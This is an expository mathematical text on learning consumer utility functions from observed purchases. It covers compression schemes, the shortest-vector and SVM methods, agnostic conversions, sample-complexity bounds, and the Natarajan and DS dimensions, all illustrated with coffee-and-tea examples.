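All these constructions require a unique highest-scoring option. Suppose the weights in the example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two goods then offer the same utility per unit of money, and (0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both score 0.6. Every mixture of the two also scores 0.6, including (0.75, 0.5, 0), which is not admissible. Ties are assumed to have probability zero, which holds if prices vary continuously. But real prices come in whole cents and may stay the same for weeks, so a tie can recur every day.

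Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz avoid the assumption by having a rule answer "don't know" when two options tie and counting that answer as a mistake. In the agnostic case, ties then add to the error of the functions that produce them. The effect on η may be small. For example, if the shopper always breaks the tie in favour of the first good, a function with a weight of 0.61 on that good predicts the choice correctly.

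Unwanted goods are harder to deal with. Suppose the budget in the example is 3, which covers everything, but the shopper has no use for the third good and buys (1, 1, 0). The only admissible bundle is (1, 1, 1), so no choice of weights gives the right prediction. A map that keeps every affordable bundle as an option solves this, because linear classes allow negative weights, and a negative weight on the third good makes (1, 1, 0) the best bundle. But the learner then loses the short list of options that made the efficient algorithm possible.

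## Compression schemes: rebuilding the rule from a few choices

Once a utility class has the linear form, the learner needs weights under which every recorded purchase scores higher than its alternatives. Many lists of weights usually qualify, and Afriat's construction showed that a rule can fit the record and still predict poorly. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz choose weights that depend on only a few of the recorded purchases. The other purchases then serve as a test of the rule, because it fits them even though they were not used to determine its weights.

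A compression scheme rebuilds a rule from a few of the examples in a record. *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) introduced the idea for yes-or-no questions. A scheme consists of a compression function and a reconstruction function. The compression function takes any record that some rule in the class fits perfectly and keeps at most k of its examples, where k does not grow with the length of the record. The reconstruction function turns the kept examples into a rule, which must be correct on the whole record, including the examples left out.

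Suppose a shopper buys coffee exactly when it costs no more than some fixed limit. The learner keeps one example, the purchase at the highest price, and predicts that the shopper will buy at that price or below. This correctly predicts every recorded purchase and refusal, because the shopper refuses only at prices above the limit. If the shopper never bought coffee, the learner keeps nothing and predicts that the shopper never will. Floyd and Warmuth give a scheme of size four for points in a plane that are positive when they lie inside an unknown upright rectangle. The learner keeps the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive points and predicts with the smallest upright rectangle around them.

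Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a class with such a scheme is learnable. Moran and Yehudayoff proved a converse for yes-or-no classes in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*. If n examples are enough to learn a class with rules from that class, then the class has a compression scheme of size at most exponential in n. An exponential size would be useless for a market with 20 goods. Linear classes have a much smaller scheme, which comes from their geometry.

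### The shortest difference vector

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz first turn each purchase into a set of difference vectors, one for each option that the buyer rejected:

z = Ψ(s, chosen option) − Ψ(s, rejected option).

Weights w predict the purchase correctly exactly when w·z > 0 for all its difference vectors. Consider a buyer with linear utility and a budget of 1 who makes four purchases of coffee and tea. In each situation, only two bundles are admissible:

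| Prices (coffee, tea) | Purchase | Rejected bundle | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 1) |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0) | (−0.33, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

Inadmissible bundles have zero features, so the purchases (1, 0) and (0, 1) are difference vectors too. The first row implies that coffee has more weight than tea, and the second implies that coffee has less than twice tea's weight. The other two rows add no further constraints.

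The learner next considers the convex hull of the difference vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and finds the shortest vector w in it. Here that vector is

w = 0.44·(1, −1) + 0.56·(−0.5, 1) = (0.16, 0.12),

with length 0.2. The resulting rule gives coffee 4/3 times the weight of tea. It therefore predicts that the buyer will spend on coffee first whenever coffee costs less than 4/3 as much as tea, which agrees with all four purchases.

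### Why D purchases are enough

Four steps show that this works for any record in the realizable case.

1. **The shortest vector is not zero.** Some list of weights fits every purchase, so it has a positive product with every difference vector, and hence with every average of them. The zero vector has product zero with everything, so it is not in the hull.
2. **The shortest vector fits every purchase.** Suppose w·z were less than |w|² for some difference vector z, where |w| is the length of w. Moving a small fraction α of the way from w to z stays inside the hull and changes the squared length by 2α(w·z − |w|²) + α²|z − w|². For small α this is negative, so w would not be the shortest vector. Hence w·z ≥ |w|² > 0 for every z. (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove only that w·z > 0, which is enough for correct prediction.)
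3. **At most D purchases determine it.** By step 2, the whole hull lies on one side of the flat surface of points v with w·v = |w|². Since w lies on this surface, any average that produces w uses only difference vectors on the surface, which has D − 1 dimensions. Carathéodory's theorem states that a point in a convex hull of D − 1 dimensions is an average of at most D of the original points. Each of these difference vectors comes from one purchase, so the learner keeps at most D purchases.
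4. **The kept purchases give the same vector back.** The learner recomputes all the difference vectors of the kept purchases and takes the shortest vector in their hull. This smaller hull lies inside the original one and still contains w, so nothing in it is shorter than w. Nothing else is equally short, because the midpoint of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than both.

In the example, the learner keeps the first two purchases and can discard the others. With two goods, two purchases would be enough even if the record had 10,000.

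Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz state their result for every feature map, but their proof needs a finite list of options in each situation. The CES map that Balcan and colleagues use keeps every affordable bundle as an option, so the list is infinite. Bundles close to the purchased one give difference vectors close to zero, so the hull of the difference vectors has no shortest vector.

CES buyers need a different scheme. If every good has a positive weight and ρ is known and below 1, each purchase fixes or bounds ratios of weights, as in the earlier equation for aⱼ/aₖ. These constraints are linear in the logarithms of the weights, so the learner can choose the shortest vector of logarithms that satisfies them all. An argument like the one above shows that at most d − 1 purchases determine this vector, so the CES class also has a small compression scheme.

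### The same weights from a support vector machine

Balcan and colleagues show that the shortest-vector scheme gives the same rule as a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning linear rules. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer devised the version for many options. In its "hard-margin" form, which allows no errors on the record, it finds the shortest list of weights v such that

v·z ≥ 1 for every difference vector z.

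The solution is v = w/|w|², where w is the shortest vector in the hull. By step 2, these weights satisfy all the constraints. For any v that satisfies them, v·w is also at least 1, because w is an average of difference vectors. The dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so |v| is at least 1/|w|, which is the length of w/|w|². Equality requires v to point in the same direction as w, so no other solution exists. Multiplying weights by a positive number does not change any prediction, so the two methods give the same rule.

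For coffee and tea, the SVM weights are (4, 3), with length 5. The purchase beats its rival by exactly 1 in each of the first two rows and by more in the other two. Rescaling the weights to length 1 reduces the smallest gap to 0.2. This gap is the margin, and no other weights of length 1 give a larger one. A large margin means that the rule is not close to a tie on any recorded purchase, but the weights may still differ from the buyer's own. A buyer who values coffee 1.05 or 1.95 times as much as tea would have made the same four purchases.

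Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz describe another compression scheme based on the margin, for classes with many features. It uses the perceptron, which goes through the record repeatedly and changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If the features have length at most 1 and the SVM weights have squared length R, the perceptron makes at most a constant times R mistakes in total, however many features there are. The learner keeps the purchases that caused mistakes before the first pass without mistakes, and running the perceptron on these alone, in the same order, reproduces the final weights. With coffee and tea, the bound is 50 mistakes, while the shortest-vector scheme keeps two purchases. The perceptron scheme is therefore useful only when D is much larger than R.

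### Finding the second-best bundle

The SVM has one constraint for each difference vector, and with 20 goods a single purchase can produce more than a million of them. Standard convex optimisation methods can work without the full list by starting from trial weights and improving them repeatedly, as long as some procedure finds a constraint that the current weights violate.

Balcan and colleagues point out that this requires only the best and second-best bundles under the trial weights. If the recorded purchase is not the best bundle, the best bundle gives a violated constraint. If the purchase is the best bundle and beats the second-best by at least 1, it beats every other bundle by at least 1. One pass through the record therefore checks every constraint. Lahaie had already used such an algorithm in more applied work on revealed preference, and Balcan and colleagues proved that it needs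 few purchases.

As before, the best bundle takes goods in decreasing order of weight per unit of price. The last good it includes is called the marginal good. Balcan and colleagues prove that the second-best admissible bundle differs from the best only by moving money from one good to another. If two goods gained money or two goods lost it, reversing part of the change would give a bundle that was better than the second-best but still not the best. This leaves about d² possible transfers.

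If the best bundle contains only part of the marginal good, the transfer must move money either from that good to a later one or from an earlier good to it. An admissible bundle has at most one partial good, which fixes the size of each transfer, so there are only d − 1 candidates. In the three-good example from the previous section, the order is 2, 1, 3 and the best bundle is (0.5, 1, 0), so good 1 is marginal. Moving money from good 1 to good 3 gives (0, 1, 0.5), worth 0.40. Moving money from good 2 to good 1 gives (1, 0, 0), worth 0.50, which is the second-best bundle. With 20 goods, the learner checks 19 candidates instead of a full list that could have over 1.8 million.

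When the best bundle consists entirely of whole goods, the algorithm published by Balcan and colleagues checks only transfers into the first good outside the bundle, so it can miss a better candidate. Suppose the prices are (1, 1, 0.1), the budget is 1 and the weights are (1, 0.5, 0.04). The best bundle is (1, 0, 0), and the only candidate the algorithm checks is (0, 1, 0), worth 0.5. But (0.9, 0, 1) also costs 1, contains only one partial good and is worth 0.94. Adding transfers from the marginal good to every later good fixes this, and the number of candidates is still d − 1.

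This case has probability zero if prices vary continuously, but all four purchases of coffee and tea belong to it. Because trial weights can be negative, the learner must also compare each purchase's score with zero, the score of every inadmissible bundle.

### Why a compressed rule predicts well

Suppose the record has m independent purchases and the scheme keeps k of them. Fix k positions in the record in advance. The rule rebuilt from the purchases in those positions does not depend on the other m − k purchases, so they are a fair test of it. If the rule's error is above ε, it predicts all m − k of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k).

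The scheme chooses the positions after seeing the record, so the proof has to cover every possible choice. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions out of m. The chance that any choice gives a rule that passes its test but has an error above ε is at most

C(m, k)·(1 − ε)^(m−k).

The rule the scheme outputs is one of these, and it passes its test because it is correct on the whole record. So once m is large enough that this expression is at most δ, the learned rule has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof resembles the one for finite classes, except that we count sets of positions instead of functions. This works even if the class is infinite, because a given record can produce only a limited number of compressed rules.

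For a buyer of ten goods with linear utility, k is 10. With ε and δ both 0.05, 1,147 purchases are enough. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 10 purchases out of 1,147, but a rule with error above 0.05 predicts all the other 1,137 correctly with probability below 5 × 10⁻²⁶. The order of the kept purchases does not matter in the shortest-vector scheme. If it did, the bound would have to include every ordering separately, and about 1,500 purchases would be needed.

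In general, the number of purchases needed is at most of order

(D·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

In both papers, the general theorem on compression has 1/δ in place of log(1/δ). D is d for linear utility and κd for SPLC utility with κ segments of known length per good. Balcan and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of (d − 1 + log(1/δ))/ε purchases to learn linear utilities, because there are d − 1 price lists at which the buyer's choices can form any pattern. For linear utilities, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by constants and a factor of log(1/ε).

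### Removing the logarithm

The factor log(1/ε) comes from counting sets of positions, because the number of sets grows with m. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, avoided this factor for stable schemes, in which deleting an example that the scheme did not keep leaves the rebuilt rule unchanged. They used this result to settle a question about the two-option SVM that had been open since 1974.

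The proof divides the record into 2k blocks of nearly equal size. The k kept examples lie in at most k of these blocks, so some set of k blocks, about half the record, contains them all. By stability, the scheme would have produced the same rule from that half alone, and the other half is therefore a fair test. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks out of 2k, whatever the length of the record. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

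(2/(m − 2k))·(k·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

Bousquet and colleagues state this for two options and define stability as keeping exactly the same examples after a deletion. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) uses the same strict definition for many options. Hanneke and Kontorovich's version in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) suits purchases better because it allows any set of options and requires only that the rebuilt rule stays the same.

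The shortest-vector scheme meets this requirement. Deleting a purchase the scheme did not keep leaves w inside the smaller hull, so w is still the shortest vector. The logarithmic factor therefore disappears, and learning linear utilities takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε purchases, which matches the lower bound up to a constant.

The improvement is also useful at realistic sizes. For ten goods with ε and δ both 0.05, the requirement falls from 1,147 purchases to 695. With both at 0.01, it falls from about 7,900 to about 3,700. This last figure allows the weights to be any numbers, yet it is lower than the 5,100 purchases that the finite-class bound required for whole-percentage weights.

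If the learner only needs a low error on average over possible records, stability gives a simpler bound. If we set aside one of m + 1 purchases at random and learn from the other m, the learned rule can be wrong about the missing purchase only if the scheme would have kept that purchase from the full set. The scheme keeps at most k purchases, so this happens with probability at most k/(m + 1). For ten goods, 199 purchases are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 5%.

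## Why compression works when no utility function fits

A compression scheme has to reconstruct a correct rule only when some function in the class fits the whole record. After a single mistaken choice, there may be no such function, and then the definition guarantees nothing. Balcan and colleagues still state a bound for the agnostic case, but without a proof. David and colleagues give the short step that was missing.

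The step is needed because the shortest-vector scheme fails on an inconsistent record. Suppose a buyer of coffee and tea has a budget of 1 and makes six purchases. The last column shows what each purchase would imply about v, the weight of coffee divided by the weight of tea, if the buyer had a linear utility function.

| Prices (coffee, tea) | Purchase | Implied range of v |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0, 0.33) | below 0.33 |
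| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | above 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | above 1 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | below 2 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 1) | below 3 |
| (4, 1) | (0.25, 0) | above 4 |

The first and last purchases are lapses, and no value of v satisfies all six conditions. The difference vectors then cancel out:

(4/9)·(0.25, −1) + (4/9)·(−0.5, 1) + (1/9)·(1, 0) = (0, 0).

These vectors come from the purchases at prices (4, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the last compared with an inadmissible bundle. Their convex hull therefore contains the zero vector, which is its shortest vector. Used as weights, the zero vector scores every bundle zero, so it can't predict any purchase.

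### Compressing the part that fits

David and colleagues show how to turn any compression scheme into one that handles every record, without increasing its size k:

1. Find a function h* in the class that makes the fewest errors on the record. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Such a function always exists, because the number of errors is a whole number.
2. Keep only the purchases that h* predicts correctly. By construction, h* fits this part of the record perfectly.
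3. Apply the ordinary scheme to this part. It keeps at most k purchases and rebuilds from them a rule ĥ that is correct on the whole part.
4. Compare the two rules on the full record. Wherever h* is right, ĥ is right too. Everywhere else h* is wrong, so ĥ cannot do worse. Hence ĥ makes no more errors than h*.

In the example, a linear buyer chooses coffee whenever the price of coffee divided by the price of tea is below v. As v rises from zero past each of the six price ratios, the number of wrong predictions goes 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, with the minimum of 2 for v between 1 and 2. Suppose the learner picks the function with v = 1.9 as h*. It is wrong about the purchases at (1, 3) and (4, 1), so the learner drops them. The shortest-vector scheme, illustrated earlier on the remaining four purchases, keeps those at (1, 1) and (2, 1) and rebuilds the weights (0.16, 0.12). These weights give v =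 4/3, which is wrong about the same two purchases as h*.

The two rules make the same predictions on the record but not everywhere else. If coffee costs 1.5 times as much as tea, h* predicts coffee and ĥ predicts tea, and none of the six purchases supports one prediction over the other. Step 4 compares the rules only on the record, so showing that ĥ does well in new situations takes a separate argument.

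The learner does not need to identify which purchases were lapses. It drops the purchases that h* predicts incorrectly, so it may drop deliberate choices and keep real lapses. In the earlier case of a shop that displays coffee exactly when it is slightly more expensive than tea, a function with v = 1.2 predicts every purchase correctly, so the learner drops nothing.

The learner replaces h* with another rule, ĥ, because h* is chosen from infinitely many functions for having the fewest errors, and in a rich class that low count may be luck, as with Afriat's functions. On the record, ĥ may do no better than h*, and for linear utilities it never does better, since ĥ is itself linear and h* already has the fewest errors of any linear rule. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) notes that ERM can fail even for learnable classes when there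 are many possible answers. Compression restricts the learner to rules it can rebuild from k recorded purchases, and there are few enough of these to check them all.

### Where the argument needs 0-1 error

Step 4 relies on 0-1 error. h* makes one full error on each purchase outside the fitted part, and no rule can make more than one error per purchase. If near misses counted for less, h* might be slightly wrong about a purchase that ĥ gets completely wrong, and ĥ could then have the higher total error.

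Step 2 would also have nothing to compress if the function were nearly right about every purchase but exactly right about none. David and colleagues construct a loss that takes only three values and for which the conversion is impossible.

### Testing every rule the learner could rebuild

The proof must still show that the error of ĥ on the record is close to its true error. As before, it takes each rule that can be rebuilt from k purchases and tests it on the other m − k. In the realizable case, one mistake was enough to reject a rule. Now even the best rule makes mistakes, so the test has to measure how often each rule makes them.

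Hoeffding's inequality gives the reliability of such a test. In n independent trials, the observed frequency of an event falls short of its true probability by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For example, a rule with a true error of 0.15 has less than a 1% chance of making 100 or fewer mistakes on 1,000 test purchases.

The scheme could keep any of C(m, k) sets of purchases. The chance that any of them gives a rule whose test understates its error by t or more is at most

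C(m, k)·e^(−2(m−k)t²).

The bound applies to the final rule even though the learner dropped some purchases before compressing, because k of the recorded purchases are still enough to rebuild that rule.

With k = 10 and t = 0.05, the bound falls below 0.05 at about 17,100 purchases. That many purchases contain about 6 × 10³⁵ sets of ten, but each set gives a misleading test with probability below 10⁻³⁷. If the order of the kept purchases mattered, as it does in the perceptron scheme, there would be about m^k candidates, and the learner would need about 20,500 purchases.

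Step 4 counts errors on all m purchases, but the test uses only m − k of them, so a small correction is needed. A rule usually fits the purchases used to build it, so including them makes its error rate look slightly too low. The error rate on the m − k test purchases can exceed the rate on all m by at most k/m, which is 0.0006 in this example.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same gap however many mistakes the rule makes. David and colleagues use a sharper inequality, in which the gap shrinks as the observed error falls. With 20,000 purchases and k = 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of about 0.047, while the sharper one gives about 0.027 for a rule that is wrong about 1% of the test purchases.

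### From the record to η + ε

The last ingredient is the function g in the class with the lowest true error, η. (If no function attains the minimum, g can be one that comes as close as necessary.) The learner does not know g, but the proof can still compare ĥ with it. Write êrr for the error rate on the record. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(ĥ) ≤ êrr(ĥ) + k/m + t
≤ êrr(h*) + k/m + t
≤ êrr(g) + k/m + t
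≤ η + s + k/m + t,

where

t = √[(ln C(m, k) + ln(2/δ)) / (2(m − k))] and s = √[ln(2/δ) / (2m)].

The first line comes from testing the rebuilt rules, the second is step 4, and the third holds because h* has the fewest errors of any function in the class. The last line applies Hoeffding's inequality to g alone, which adds little to the bound because g does not depend on the record and the inequality has to cover only one function. Each use of Hoeffding's inequality fails with probability at most δ/2.

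The excess error ε is therefore at most s + t + k/m, which shrinks towards zero as the record grows. For a linear buyer of ten goods, with ε and δ both 0.05, about 26,500 purchases are enough. If the best linear function is wrong in 10% of situations, the learned rule is then wrong in at most 15%, with probability at least 95%. The same method needed only 1,147 purchases in the realizable case, because telling an error rate of 10% from one of 15% takes far more data than noticing that a supposedly perfect rule has made a mistake.

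For Leontief utility, k is 1, and the learner needs about 6,000 purchases. A single purchase was enough when the buyer never lapsed.

### The published bounds

David and colleagues state the excess error as at most

100·√[(k log(m/k) + k + log(1/δ)) / m].

The factor of 100 keeps the proof simple but makes the formula a poor guide to how many purchases are needed in practice. Taken literally, the formula would require about 780 million purchases in the ten-good example.

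Balcan and colleagues give a sample complexity of order (d log(d/ε) + 1/δ)/ε² for a class with a compression scheme of size d. The term 1/δ should be log(1/δ), as in the later paper. The printed bound is still true, since 1/δ is larger than log(1/δ), but it greatly overstates the number of samples needed for high confidence. With d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, the numerator is about 10,053 as printed and about 62 with the logarithm.

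Both bounds contain another logarithm, which comes from counting sets of positions. *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (2018) proves that some schemes cannot avoid it. Hanneke and Kontorovich removed it for stable schemes.

The shortest-vector scheme is stable, but the conversion can make it unstable. Suppose the learner in the example breaks ties between functions in favour of coffee, and the purchase at (3, 1), which the scheme did not keep, is deleted. Functions with v above 4 now make two errors, the same number as functions with v between 1 and 2, so the learner chooses one with v above 4. It then compresses a different set of purchases and rebuilds a different rule. The bound for stable schemes therefore does not automatically apply to the converted scheme.

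### The cost of not knowing which purchases to keep

A much shorter record probably contains the purchases needed to build a good rule, so most of the 26,500 purchases serve to identify that rule. Cohen and colleagues use an argument in their algorithm that shows why.

Someone who knew g could compress only the purchases that g predicts correctly. If we count a mistake by the rebuilt rule only when g was right about the same purchase, the rebuilt rule makes no mistakes on the record, so the calculation for the realizable case applies unchanged. With 1,147 purchases, the probability is at least 0.95 that the rebuilt rule is wrong and g is right in at most 5% of new situations. In that case, the rebuilt rule's error is at most η + 0.05.

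So a record of 1,147 purchases very probably contains ten that are enough to rebuild a rule almost as good as the best in the class. The learner cannot identify those ten because g is unknown.

Cohen and colleagues also explain why the realizable learner should be a compression scheme. With an arbitrary learner, the only obvious way to cover the purchases that g predicts correctly is to run the learner on every subset of the record, and each run produces a candidate. A record of 1,147 purchases has about 10³⁴⁵ subsets but only about 10²⁴ subsets of ten purchases. The amount of data needed to tell candidates apart grows in proportion to the logarithm of their number. With 10³⁴⁵ candidates, this logarithm is of the same order as the length of the record and grows in proportion to it.

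### Classes without a known small scheme

Linear, CES and Leontief utilities all have small compression schemes, but a learner may want to use a class with no known small scheme. David and colleagues show that any class learnable in the realizable case has a scheme whose size grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the record's length. They build it by boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one.

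Suppose a learner needs d₀ examples to reach an error of 1/3 with probability 2/3. Take a record of purchases that some function in the class fits, and consider all the rules the learner could produce from d₀ of those purchases. However we weight the recorded purchases, at least one of these rules correctly predicts at least two thirds of them by weight. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from game theory, then implies that we can weight the rules so that, for every recorded purchase, the rules that predict it correctly have at least two thirds of the total weight.

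About 20 ln m rules, drawn at random according to these weights, can preserve a majority for the correct answer on every purchase. The compressed record contains the purchases that trained the selected rules and some extra bits that show which purchases belong to which rule. To rebuild the final rule, the learner retrains the selected rules and takes their majority vote.

For a record of a million purchases, this takes about 276 rules. If d₀ is 25, the scheme keeps at most 6,900 purchases, less than 1% of the record. The four-step conversion then makes the scheme agnostic. David and colleagues prove the equivalence of realizable and agnostic learnability this way. The vote may not correspond to any function in the class, so in this construction ĥ can make fewer errors on the record than h*.

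### A conversion that invents the purchases

David and colleagues wrote that they knew of no proof that turns a realizable learner directly into an agnostic one without compression. Hopkins and colleagues later found one for many settings, with an algorithm of three steps:

1. Collect a group of situations and ignore what the agent bought in them. Separately, collect a record of situations with purchases.
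2. List every sequence of purchases that some function in the class would make in the first group. Run the realizable learner on the group once for each sequence, as if those purchases had really occurred.
3. Output whichever of the resulting rules makes the fewest errors on the separate record.

The six price lists in the coffee and tea example allow only seven sequences of purchases, one for each range of v between neighbouring price ratios. The learner therefore produces at most seven rules and compares them on new purchases.

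The method works because one of the sequences consists of the purchases that g would have made. Since g fits that sequence perfectly, the realizable learner's guarantee applies, and with probability at least 1 − δ/2 its rule disagrees with g in at most a fraction ε/2 of new situations. The rule's error is then at most η + ε/2. If the number of rules is finite, a large enough record suffices to find one that is nearly as good.

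The collection of rules may not contain a good approximation to every function in the class, but for any function fixed in advance, it contains one with high probability. Hopkins and colleagues call such a collection a non-uniform cover. This is enough because g does not depend on which situations the learner collects.

Both conversions reduce a large class to a limited set of candidates and then use real purchases to choose among them. Compression builds the candidates from the agent's actual purchases, while Hopkins and colleagues build them from purchases that would be optimal under functions in the class. For linear utilities, the second approach also gives a manageable number of candidates. The optimal purchases in each situation depend only on how the goods rank by value for money under the function. With d goods and n situations, the number of combinations of rankings grows roughly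 as n^(d−1) at most.

With CES and Leontief utilities, however, any change in the weights changes the amounts bought, so even one situation allows infinitely many possible purchases. Step 2 then produces an infinite list, and the guarantee in step 3 no longer holds. Compression avoids this problem because a finite record contains only finitely many sets of k purchases.

In exchange, the method of Hopkins and colleagues can exploit knowledge about prices. They use an example from Benedek and Itai, which can be restated in terms of shopping. Suppose the price of coffee is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The class contains one buyer who always buys coffee and, for every finite set of prices, a buyer who buys only at those prices. In the realizable case, a single observation is enough, because a buyer of the second kind almost never sees a price at which they buy.

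This class has no compression scheme of fixed size because its members can produce any pattern of purchases and refusals at any finite list of prices. The three-step method needs only one price in its first group. An invented purchase at that price gives the rule "always buys", an invented refusal gives "never buys", and the separate record shows which rule is wrong less often.

Hopkins and colleagues still listed the case of unlimited options as an open problem in the 2024 journal version of their paper. Hanneke, Meng and Shaeiri solved it in *Representation Preserving Multiclass Agnostic to Realizable Reduction* (2025). Their reduction is also the first for many options to be representation preserving, meaning roughly that its final rule has the same form as the original learner's rules. A vote among hundreds of rules does not have this property. The property matters less for linear utilities,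 because the shortest-vector scheme already rebuilds a linear rule.

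## How many observed choices are needed

For a buyer of ten goods, the compression argument needed 1,147 purchases when some linear utility function fitted exactly, and 26,500 when none did. A better proof could lower the second figure, but most of the difference would remain, because the number of purchases any algorithm needs grows in proportion to 1/ε with an exact fit and to 1/ε² without one as ε shrinks.

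### Two nearly equal options

Suppose a shopper faces the same prices every day and buys either coffee or tea, choosing a favourite 52.5% of the time and the other drink 47.5%. The learner is given the two options but not which one is the favourite. Predicting the wrong drink raises the error by 0.05, so if ε is just below 0.05, the learner has to identify the favourite.

The best method is to count purchases and name the more frequent drink. After m purchases, coffee's observed share typically differs from its true share by about 0.5/√m, and the count is reliable only once this error is well below 0.025. Being right 95% of the time takes about 1,080 purchases. If the gap between the two drinks is ε, it takes about 2.7/ε² purchases.

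When a rule must fit the choices exactly, one mistake is enough to reject it, so 59 purchases give a 95% chance of rejecting a rule with an error of ε = 0.05. Halving ε roughly doubles the 59 but quadruples the 1,080.

A cleverer algorithm would not help, because each purchase carries so little information. The relative entropy between the two shoppers, which measures how easily one purchase tells them apart, is of order ε², and it adds up to order mε² over m purchases. Any method of guessing which shopper produced the record therefore fails with probability at least about e^(−mε²), ignoring constants. To keep this probability below δ, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² purchases. Pabbaraju (2026) uses a general form of this argument in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*.

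The number of observed choices needed grows with the number of goods, d, because the learner may have to answer many separate questions from the same data. If there are d − 1 equally common price lists and a different question for each, only about one in every d − 1 purchases helps answer any given question, so the number of choices needed rises to order d/ε².

### Agents who almost fit

The shopper above is so unpredictable that even the best rule is wrong 47.5% of the time. Small error rates are easier to measure. In 10,000 purchases, a rule that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 mistakes, give or take 50, while a rule that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100, give or take 10.

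The sharper inequality that David and colleagues use takes advantage of this. If a scheme keeps k of m purchases, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error of the rebuilt rule differs from its error rate on the record, êrr, by less than

√(τ·êrr) + τ, where τ = 50·(k log(m/k) + log(1/δ))/m.

If the rule makes no mistakes on the record, the gap is τ, which shrinks like 1/m and gives the 1/ε rate. If êrr is much larger than τ, the square root dominates and shrinks like 1/√m, which gives the 1/ε² rate.

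To express the requirement in terms of η, we also have to compare the record of the best function in the class with its true error. David and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for this step, so their final agnostic bound loses the advantage of a small η. An inequality that accounts for the lower variability of rare mistakes preserves it. The number of purchases is then of order

(k log(m/k) + log(1/δ))·(η/ε² + 1/ε).

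The two terms in the last bracket are equal when η = ε. With ε = 0.01, the bracket is 100 for an agent whose choices the best function predicts perfectly, 200 for η = 0.01, 1,100 for η = 0.1 and 4,100 for η = 0.4. So if the best function mispredicts an agent 1% of the time, the learner needs only about twice as much data as it would for a perfect fit. The learner can calculate the gap from êrr without knowing η.

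### The Natarajan dimension

B. K. Natarajan introduced a dimension in the late 1980s to measure how many separate questions a class of functions leaves open. A class shatters a set of situations if we can name two different bundles for each situation so that, whichever of the two we pick in each situation, some function in the class produces all of those picks. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

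When the only goods are coffee and tea, linear demand has dimension 1. At equal prices, some linear buyers choose coffee and others choose tea. But no pair of price lists allows all four combinations of choices. For example, a buyer who chooses tea at equal prices will not choose coffee when it costs twice as much as tea.

With d goods the dimension is at least d − 1, as Balcan and colleagues show with the following construction. The budget is always 1, and there is one price list for each good j from 2 to d. On list j, goods 1 and j cost 1 and every other good costs 10. Give good 1 a weight of 2 and each other good a weight of either 3 or 1. On list j, good 1 offers 2 units of utility per unit of money, good j offers 3 or 1, and the rest offer at most 0.3. The buyer therefore takes good j if its weight is 3 and good 1 if its weight is 1. We can set these weights independently, so all 2^(d−1)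 combinations occur. (The weights printed in the paper are 2 and 1, with 1 for the first good, which produces ties.)

For instance, with four goods and weights (2, 3, 1, 3), the buyer takes good 2 on the first list, good 1 on the second and good 4 on the third.

Linear demand cannot shatter more than d − 1 price lists. Suppose it shattered d lists, and let zᵢ be the difference between the two bundles the shattering uses for list i. For any d vectors in d dimensions, we can find numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ is either the zero vector or (−1, …, −1). Since the class shatters the lists, some non-negative weights w give w·zᵢ the same sign as cᵢ wherever cᵢ is not zero. Then w·Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ is positive. But it also equals either zero or minus the sum of the weights, neither of which is positive, so we have a contradiction. Ties aside, the Natarajan dimension of linear demand is exactly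 d − 1.

The d/ε² growth in the number of observed choices needed is unavoidable. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) shows that, in general, any agnostic learner needs at least on the order of (Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, where Nat is the Natarajan dimension.

### The DS dimension

When there are many options, a class can be hard to learn even if its Natarajan dimension is small. Consider two price lists. On the first, shoppers buy coffee, tea or cocoa, and on the second they buy bread, rice or oats. The class contains six types of shopper:

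| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| coffee | bread |
| tea | bread |
| tea | rice |
| cocoa | rice |
| cocoa | oats |
| coffee | oats |

No two drinks both occur with the same two foods, so the Natarajan dimension is 1. Yet a learner who knows either the drink or the food still has two possibilities for the other. This is a version of an example in Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*.

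The six types form a pseudo-cube, which is a finite, non-empty set of patterns where, for every pattern and every situation, another pattern differs from it only in that situation. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension is the largest number of situations on which the class contains a pseudo-cube, so here it is 2. Every set of situations that a class shatters in Natarajan's sense gives a pseudo-cube, so the DS dimension is at least the Natarajan dimension.

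If a pattern is drawn at random from a pseudo-cube and the learner sees all its purchases except one, at least two equally likely answers remain, so any guess is wrong at least half the time. Suppose one situation has probability 1 − 4ε and the others share the remaining 4ε. A learner that has seen fewer than half of these rare situations must guess in the rest, so its error is about ε or more. Seeing half of them takes on the order of DS/ε examples, even in the realizable case.

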